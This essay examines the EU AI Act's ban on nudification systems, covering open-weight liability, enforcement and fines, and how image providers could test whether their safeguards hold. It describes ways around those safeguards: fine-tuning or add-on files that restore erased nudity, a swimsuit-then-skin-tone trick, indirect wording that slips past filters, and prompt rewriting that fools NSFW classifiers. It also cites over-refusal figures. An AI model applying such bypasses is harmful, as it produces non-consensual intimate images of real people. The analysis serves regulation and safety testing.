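How the ban applies to open-weight models depends mostly on these three words, which the regulation doesn't define. They appear in paragraph 1a, where the test is whether the system produces the material without such a modification, and in recital 12, where safeguards have to withstand foreseeable circumvention that doesn't involve such a modification.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models contain a superficially similar idea, though it serves a different purpose and nothing in the regulation connects it to the ban. Under these rules, a company that changes someone else's model enough becomes the provider of a new one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission generally presumes this when the change uses more than a third of the computation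 that trained the original. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, a third would be about 50,000 GPU-hours, roughly 750,000 times the four minutes it took to restore an erased object to version 1.4. If the same threshold applied to the ban, practically no fine-tuning would count as significant, and publishers would have to build models that withstand all of it.

A regulator could instead look at the kind of change and treat anything that alters a model's weights as significant. Publishers would prefer this, but it would let a company comply with a superficial erasure that anyone could reverse in minutes. Or the regulator could ask how much skill and effort the change takes. That fits recital 12 best, because the recital speaks of *foreseeable* circumvention, and people tend to use whatever is easy. On this reading, the likely answers are:

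| Change to an erased model | What it takes | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a separate filter | Editing the code that runs the model | Almost certainly not |
| Adding a learned embedding | Loading a small file, with no change to the weights | Probably not |
| Putting back the original text encoder | Swapping one component for a public copy | Probably not |
| Fine-tuning on harmless pictures | Ordinary personalisation, after which nudity may return by accident | Doubtful |
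| Fine-tuning on nude pictures | Minutes of training with standard tools | Doubtful |
| Training a new model | Large datasets and many thousands of GPU-hours | Yes |

The doubtful rows matter most, and both sides have serious arguments. If fine-tuning doesn't count as significant, it may be impossible to release a capable image model openly in the Union, since no known method withstands deliberate retraining for long. Lawmakers made an allowance for open-source releases, so they probably didn't intend that. But even harmless fine-tuning can bring nudity back, so a publisher could hardly call its return unforeseeable.

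The answer for a given model could also change after its release. Training an add-on that restores nudity takes some knowledge, but once someone shares the file, others only have to download it. A modification that was arguably significant at release might then become trivial, and the publisher's duty to correct reported misuse would become important.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

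AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban but worried about its effect on open-source developers. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief on the drafts, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that nobody can rule out jailbreaks (tricks that disable a system's restrictions). They would hold providers liable only for failing to provide adequate safeguards, and would not ban systems that people can get around only "with considerable effort". If a third party strips the safeguards from a model and builds something on it, they want the third party, rather than the original provider, to be liable.

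The two proposals can conflict, for example when someone can strip the safeguards in a few minutes. The test based on effort would then hold the original provider responsible, while the rule about third parties would excuse the provider. The final law is closer to the test based on effort. Paragraph 1a has no general exemption for a provider whose model someone else has altered, only the undefined phrase about significant modification.

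Köver nevertheless writes that the new rules account for the concern, because someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. Alexandersson similarly treats a developer who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion or Flux to undress people, or makes a LoRA for that purpose, as a provider. That developer's intended purpose is the forbidden one, so the ban clearly applies. But making the modifier liable doesn't by itself release the original publisher, which may itself have put an inadequately protected system on the market.

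It is unclear whether the ban covers model weights on their own. Article 5 prohibits certain AI *systems*, and weights do nothing until someone adds software to run them. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to prohibited practices, but thinks it isn't obvious that distributing weights counts as offering a system. Recital 12 refers to open-source releases, but this shows only that some open releases are covered. A model packaged with a simple interface is easier to classify as a system than weights alone.

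Responsibility may matter less to victims if the person who modified the model is anonymous or abroad. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50 were depicted in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22, the largest group with live pages, appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models. The current text probably doesn't cover a gateway site that only links to someone else's system.

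### Two invented providers

Suppose a company hosts an image editor where users upload a photograph and type what they want changed. The company has erased nudity from its model, blocks requests to undress people, and checks every result for intimate parts that weren't visible in the original. It also records attempted misuse and has a button for reporting problems.

The editor isn't intended for nudification, so the company can rely on its safeguards. Nude edits are still foreseeable, because users supply real people's faces and a model with nudity erased can usually still produce some if prompted deviously enough. The case therefore depends on whether the safeguards are adequate. They work at several stages and users can't remove them. If the company tests them against current attacks and can show that forbidden images are very rare, it probably complies.

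Suppose a researcher reports a way around the editor's safeguards. She asks the editor to put the person in a swimsuit, then asks for the swimsuit to match the person's skin. Under the Dutch order, a single failure like this might have led to a penalty, but it wouldn't make the editor illegal under the EU ban. The company would still have observed misuse to correct. It could compare each result in a series of edits with the first photograph instead of the previous image. If it ignored the report for weeks while other users copied the trick, it would be hard to argue that its safeguards were adequate, however well they had done in earlier tests.

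A second company publishes the weights of a similar editor, with a program that runs it on a home computer. It has used one of the more robust erasure methods and has never released the original model. It has almost certainly put a system on the market, because it included the program.

The publisher can't rely on filters, since users can delete them, so protection depends almost entirely on the erasure. The erasure has to withstand ordinary and adversarial prompts, and probably also learned embeddings, because none of these modifies the model significantly. Attackers with the weights can search for such inputs for as long as they like. An image-editing model is particularly hard to protect because the user's photograph supplies most of the picture.

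Even if the erased model passes those tests, someone can restore nudity by fine-tuning. The publisher has a good case if that counts as a significant technical modification. Otherwise, it needs a model that withstands deliberate retraining, which no erasure method reliably provides. It could best argue that it used the state of the art and that the law requires only reasonable measures. A regulator could reply that the publisher could have hosted the editor instead. The publisher could lower its legal risk by filtering nudity from the training data as well, or by releasing a model that generates images from text but doesn't edit photographs, though it would still face more risk than the host.

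### Complaints that the test is vague

Seck and Maier complained in March that the drafts gave too little detail about which measures would be sufficient, and that companies might interpret "effective" differently. They wanted the law to make providers explain how their safeguards work, and how well, in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims. The final text adds examples and the word "demonstrably", but it doesn't set a failure rate, require a test or oblige anyone to publish results.

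Some vagueness may be unavoidable. A law that named particular methods in 2023 might have named ESD, and providers could still comply today by using it. A general standard can become more demanding as methods improve, but companies have to guess what it requires now and face large fines if they guess wrong.

The European Commission defends the ban mainly on the ground that it acts before the harm is done. In the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen argues that taking an image down afterwards, or labelling it as artificial, is not nearly enough, so the law bans the tools. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty" before the ban. The new law removes that uncertainty, at least for apps that advertise undressing.

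AlgorithmWatch and other campaign groups raised a different objection after lawmakers agreed the final deal. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, the harms are real, but lawmakers added the ban to a package presented as technical simplification, even though the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The groups think the ban drew attention away from safeguards that the same package delayed or weakened.

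The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it began to apply and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before the guidance is final. Even the final version may not settle what the disputed phrases mean. The draft complements the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes as non-binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on interpretation.

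### Fines and enforcement

National authorities and the AI Office, a department of the Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office alone supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and those embedded in very large platforms or search engines. It would therefore supervise Grok on X. A national authority would supervise the hosted editor if its owner had built it on another company's model. According to the European Commission, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

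Investigators can demand information, inspect a company's premises and order a system off the market. But the process may be slow. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, while Grok's flood of sexualised images took only 11 days. For systems inside very large platforms, recital 32 also makes the platform's own risk assessments the starting point, but X's assessments had left out Grok.

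Soares reported in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. In Germany, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is responsible for enforcement. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its duties under the AI Act. The Commission has also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading.

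The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, as William Fry explains. For prohibited practices, the higher amount also applies to companies just above that size, which the regulation calls small mid-caps.

| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large | €10 billion | €700 million |
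| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million |
| Small | €2 million | €140,000 |

Fines for small companies are capped at a fixed sum or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. Taken literally, this means that a start-up with no turnover that gives away an open-weight model couldn't be fined. Authorities could still order it to stop distributing the model, but that wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

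## How a provider could show that generation is prevented

Neither the European Union's ban nor any of the court orders prescribes a test, so a provider has to restate its legal duty as a claim that an experiment could disprove.

A testable claim might be: "When someone uploads a photograph of an adult and tries to undress the person, fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000 produces a realistic image that exposes an intimate part." "Our safeguards reliably prevent intimate images" is too vague to test. The provider also has to state who is trying, because one blunt request is much easier to stop than a week of work by an expert. To satisfy the Dutch order, the claim would have to include partial undressing and give a rate close to zero. No claim about outputs would be enough to satisfy the Munich order on song lyrics, because that order also covers what the model contains.

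### The layers of a hosted service

A hosted service can stop a forbidden image at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes one such system. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data. When a user sends a request, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. If the request passes, a separate safety model, the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded pictures and can block the request before the image model runs. The monitor also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

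Account enforcement works across many requests. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes monitoring for attempts to sexualise children and scanning uploads for abuse images. For biological hazards, the system card says that OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Smaller companies can use existing tools for part of this. OpenAI offers other developers a free moderation model that scores text or images for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

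The system card does not list unlearning or concept erasure among these layers. An erased model would add protection when a request has got past the prompt checks and the output check might miss the result. Erasure is also harder to defeat in a hosted service, where users normally can't access the weights.

Erasure adds little to filters if the erased model fails on the same requests they do. A prompt that describes nudity without naming it may get past both a text filter and a method like UCE, which edits how the model processes particular words. A method that changes how the model handles pictures might stop more of the requests that the filters miss. A provider can measure how much erasure adds by switching off the filters in a closed test and sending the same attacks to the original and erased models.

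### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that was part of a chat model and could also transform uploaded pictures. To test its safeguards, OpenAI collected thousands of conversations in which people had tried to get around them, and replayed these automatically. When the system only blocked prompts and outputs, 4.5% of the attempts produced something that broke OpenAI's policies. When the chat model could also refuse requests, that rate fell by about a third, to 2.9%, but the share of permitted requests that the system refused more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

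The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and compares them with the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to produce forbidden images, so the reported rates don't measure how often such images appear in everyday use.

| Model | Sexual prompts: harmless image | Sexual prompts: blocked | Sexual prompts: forbidden image shown | All prompts: forbidden image shown |
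|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 1.41% |

For sexual prompts, prevention came mostly from blocking, whereas Sunburst produced a harmless picture for 88% of the prompts for hateful images. But a block can come before or after the image model runs, so these figures don't show what the model would have drawn without filters. A regulator couldn't tell from the card whether the model itself had lost the ability to produce nudity.

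There were also few sexual prompts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193, of which four produced a forbidden image with the old version, one with Sunburst and two with Flare. OpenAI reports that none of the reductions in forbidden images was statistically significant, and warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts. These are not its newest figures, since its *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

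### How many tests a claim needs

If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of producing a forbidden image, close to the rate OpenAI reported in 2025, the chance of getting at least one is about 26% after ten attempts and just over 50% after 23. Suspending the account after three attempts would limit the chance to about 9%, unless the user opens another account. But real attempts are not independent. A blocked request may fail every time it is repeated, while a user who finds wording that works can reuse it on hundreds of photographs.

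On a popular service, one failure in 10,000 gives an average of 100 forbidden images in a million attempts.

Showing that a rate is low takes many tests. Suppose a provider runs $n$ random tests and sees no failures. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

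| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Forbidden images per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.4% | 74,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The row for 39 tests comes from the Images 2.5 card, which reports a failure rate of 0.00% for extremist images. The percentages in that category fit a set of only 39 prompts, so the true failure rate for such prompts could be as high as 7.4%. Sunburst failed on one of 193 sexual prompts, so its true rate for those could be as high as 2.4%. The Dutch order might require a rate of about one in 2 million, and to show that, a provider would need about 6 million tests without a failure.

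All of these limits apply only to prompts like those tested, and an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random from the provider's list.

### Why two good layers can fail together

If a prompt check misses 5% of forbidden requests and an output check misses 2% of forbidden images, the combined failure rate could be anything from zero to 2%. A provider can multiply the two rates to get 0.1% only if the checks fail independently.

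Suppose that 5% of forbidden requests use indirect wording that always gets past the prompt check, and that the output check misses 40% of the resulting images because they are unusual. If both checks catch everything else, the prompt check still misses 5% of all forbidden requests and the output check misses 2%. But they now fail together on 2% of requests, 20 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the two rates. An attacker who notices the pattern will send only indirect requests and succeed 40% of the time.

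Using the same monitor for inputs and outputs, as OpenAI does, could make failures of this kind more likely, because any gap in how the monitor applies the policy affects both checks. A second check by the same model is still useful, because a finished image can show prohibited content that was not apparent from the prompt.

Attackers can also target the output check. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* tested classifiers, including general AI models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, on 36,000 generated images containing sexual and other unsafe content. The classifiers mislabeled between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images. The researchers then trained a language model to rewrite prompts, which made the resulting images up to six times as likely to escape detection. The weakness carried over to hosted image services and to two video generators, Sora and Veo 3.

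A provider should therefore measure how often the whole system fails under attack. Tests of single layers are still useful for finding which one needs work.

### Independent tests of current services

The best published measurements of deployed image services come from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company White Circle. They had a program search for text prompts that got female nudity past the safeguards. On each service, the program used 2,500 requests to learn what worked and another 1,500 to apply it. It sent every prompt three times, and a prompt counted as a success if people confirmed an explicit violation in at least one of the three images. The final success rates were 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 13.3% for OpenAI's older DALL·E 3. The reported range of about 3% to 13% for bypassed filters comes from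 these figures. On a fourth service, Leonardo.ai, the rate was already 40% during the learning stage.

The range is out of date because White Circle later tested two newer models. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, both did worse than their predecessors.

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |
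| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |

White Circle doesn't know why. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two guesses, that more capable models follow unusual instructions better and that developers put capability ahead of safeguards.

In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Flare failed on 1.04% of sexual prompts, down from 2.07% for the old version. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's figures are consistent with a fall from four failures to two, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also used fixed prompts, while White Circle's program adapted to each model. White Circle gave every prompt three chances, so GPT-Image-2's rate per image is between 1.1% and 3.3%, a range that includes OpenAI's figure for the old version. White Circle also reached the models through a developer interface, which may not have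 all the layers of ChatGPT.

White Circle's figures are also limited because members of the research team judged the images, and they agreed only moderately on what counted as a violation. The tests used text prompts without uploaded photographs, so they don't measure how easily someone could digitally undress a real person.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also show how much depends on the detector. NudeNet, which many studies of concept erasure use, found only 8% of the violations that people had confirmed in DALL·E 3's images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with detailed instructions, found 70%. If a detector finds a share $r$ of violations, then $n$ tests in which it finds none support only

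$$p < \frac{3}{rn}$$

After 3,000 such tests, the limit is about 0.14% with Gemini and 1.25% with NudeNet. Detectors can also overcount successes. When the researchers reran one earlier attack, the attack's own judge counted 55 of 75 prompts as successes, while the better-calibrated judge counted five.

Filter settings make a large difference even when the image model stays the same. The researchers put FLUX.2, an open-weight model, behind OpenAI's moderation filter. An older attack produced violations in 13% of images with a lenient threshold and in none with a strict one. In a small run scored by the automatic judge, about 3% of the prompts from White Circle's own program still got past the strict threshold.

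For open-weight models, a much milder test can be enough to find a failure. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, gave the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, the same plain request to make a person topless. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that seven complied. AI Forensics also set up decoy editors that recorded requests without producing pictures. The decoys received more than 1,000 requests in seven days. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests tried to undress someone. That is about 600 such attempts in a week on a few obscure web pages, so any provider of a popular editor should expect many.

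### A test for a hosted image editor

The company that owns the hypothetical hosted editor from the previous section could use these results to design a test. It could start with photographs of adult volunteers who have explicitly consented to the particular test images. Their consent should keep this part of the testing outside the European ban. People would label a sample of the outputs using the list of intimate parts in recital 12, and the company would measure how many of the violations its detector finds.

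To estimate ordinary misuse, the company could run the kinds of request its users actually make, in every language it serves, on the volunteers' photographs. If the detector finds 70% of violations, the company would need about 43,000 tests with no detected violations to support a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The company needs a separate test for determined attackers. The number of attackers matters more in this test than the number of images, because one attacker's thousand attempts are variations on a few ideas. Suppose 30 skilled people each have a week, full knowledge of the safeguards and permission to adapt, and none of them succeeds. The same calculation with $n = 30$ shows that up to 10% of similar attackers might still succeed. This result is weaker than the one for ordinary requests, but the company can report both and explain that they measure different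 things.

The company should then repeat the attacks with one layer switched off at a time. If forbidden images remain rare with every filter off, the model has lost much of its ability to produce them, or at least is hard to prompt into producing them. If they become common, the service depends on its filters to block them.

A new model or filter makes earlier test results unreliable, as the higher rates for the newer OpenAI and Google models suggest. The company would have to test again after every major update and whenever someone reports a new way around the safeguards, because a fix for one prompt may not cover variations of it. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a BBC investigation in which slight changes to harmless prompts led ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images, despite safeguards added after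 disclosures in January 2026.

White Circle wants independent testing to be mandatory, according to Watson. Outside testers have less reason than the provider to choose easy prompts, but they usually can't switch off a filter or count real requests. The most convincing evidence would come from outside testers if the provider gave them that access.

### Permission to test for child sexual abuse material

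None of this can simply be repeated for sexual images of children, because a successful attack could be a crime. In Britain, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images even when testing a model's safety, as PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explains. The UK government concluded that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. xAI had the same difficulty in the Amsterdam case.

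Providers can gather some evidence without generating abuse images. They can test a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses, but a filter may treat the substitute differently from abuse images. They can also test the filters separately. Hash matching compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it is of little use against newly generated ones. Detecting those requires a classifier, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market that can detect new material. Their makers publish little about accuracy, partly because possessing the images needed to measure it is illegal, though OpenAI now lists a model card for its own classifier.

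Recital 13 of the European Union's regulation is meant to allow direct tests. It says that the ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material should not stop people from using a system where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the law does not treat their conduct as wrongful. Its examples include legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban.

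This removes an obstacle in the AI Act but probably not the one in criminal law. The defence has to exist under national law, and under recital 15 the new bans don't prevent prosecution under other laws. A tester in a country without a clear defence might therefore comply with the AI Act and still commit a crime. A careful company would first get permission from the national authorities, or run the test in a country where the defence is clear.

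In the United Kingdom, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates for authorisation. The original bill covered only investigations of child abuse image generators. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the plan to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

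Authorisation gives testers more certainty than recital 13 does, and lets the government control who handles the material. But it could exclude independent researchers whom ministers don't choose. It takes effect only once ministers make the regulations and name the testers. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

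If a system failed once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 30,000 attempts would create about 30 abuse images, which even authorised testers would have to store or destroy under strict rules. They could reduce the number of images by testing the prompt checks first without running the image model, and by stopping once they had found enough failures to show that the safeguards were inadequate.
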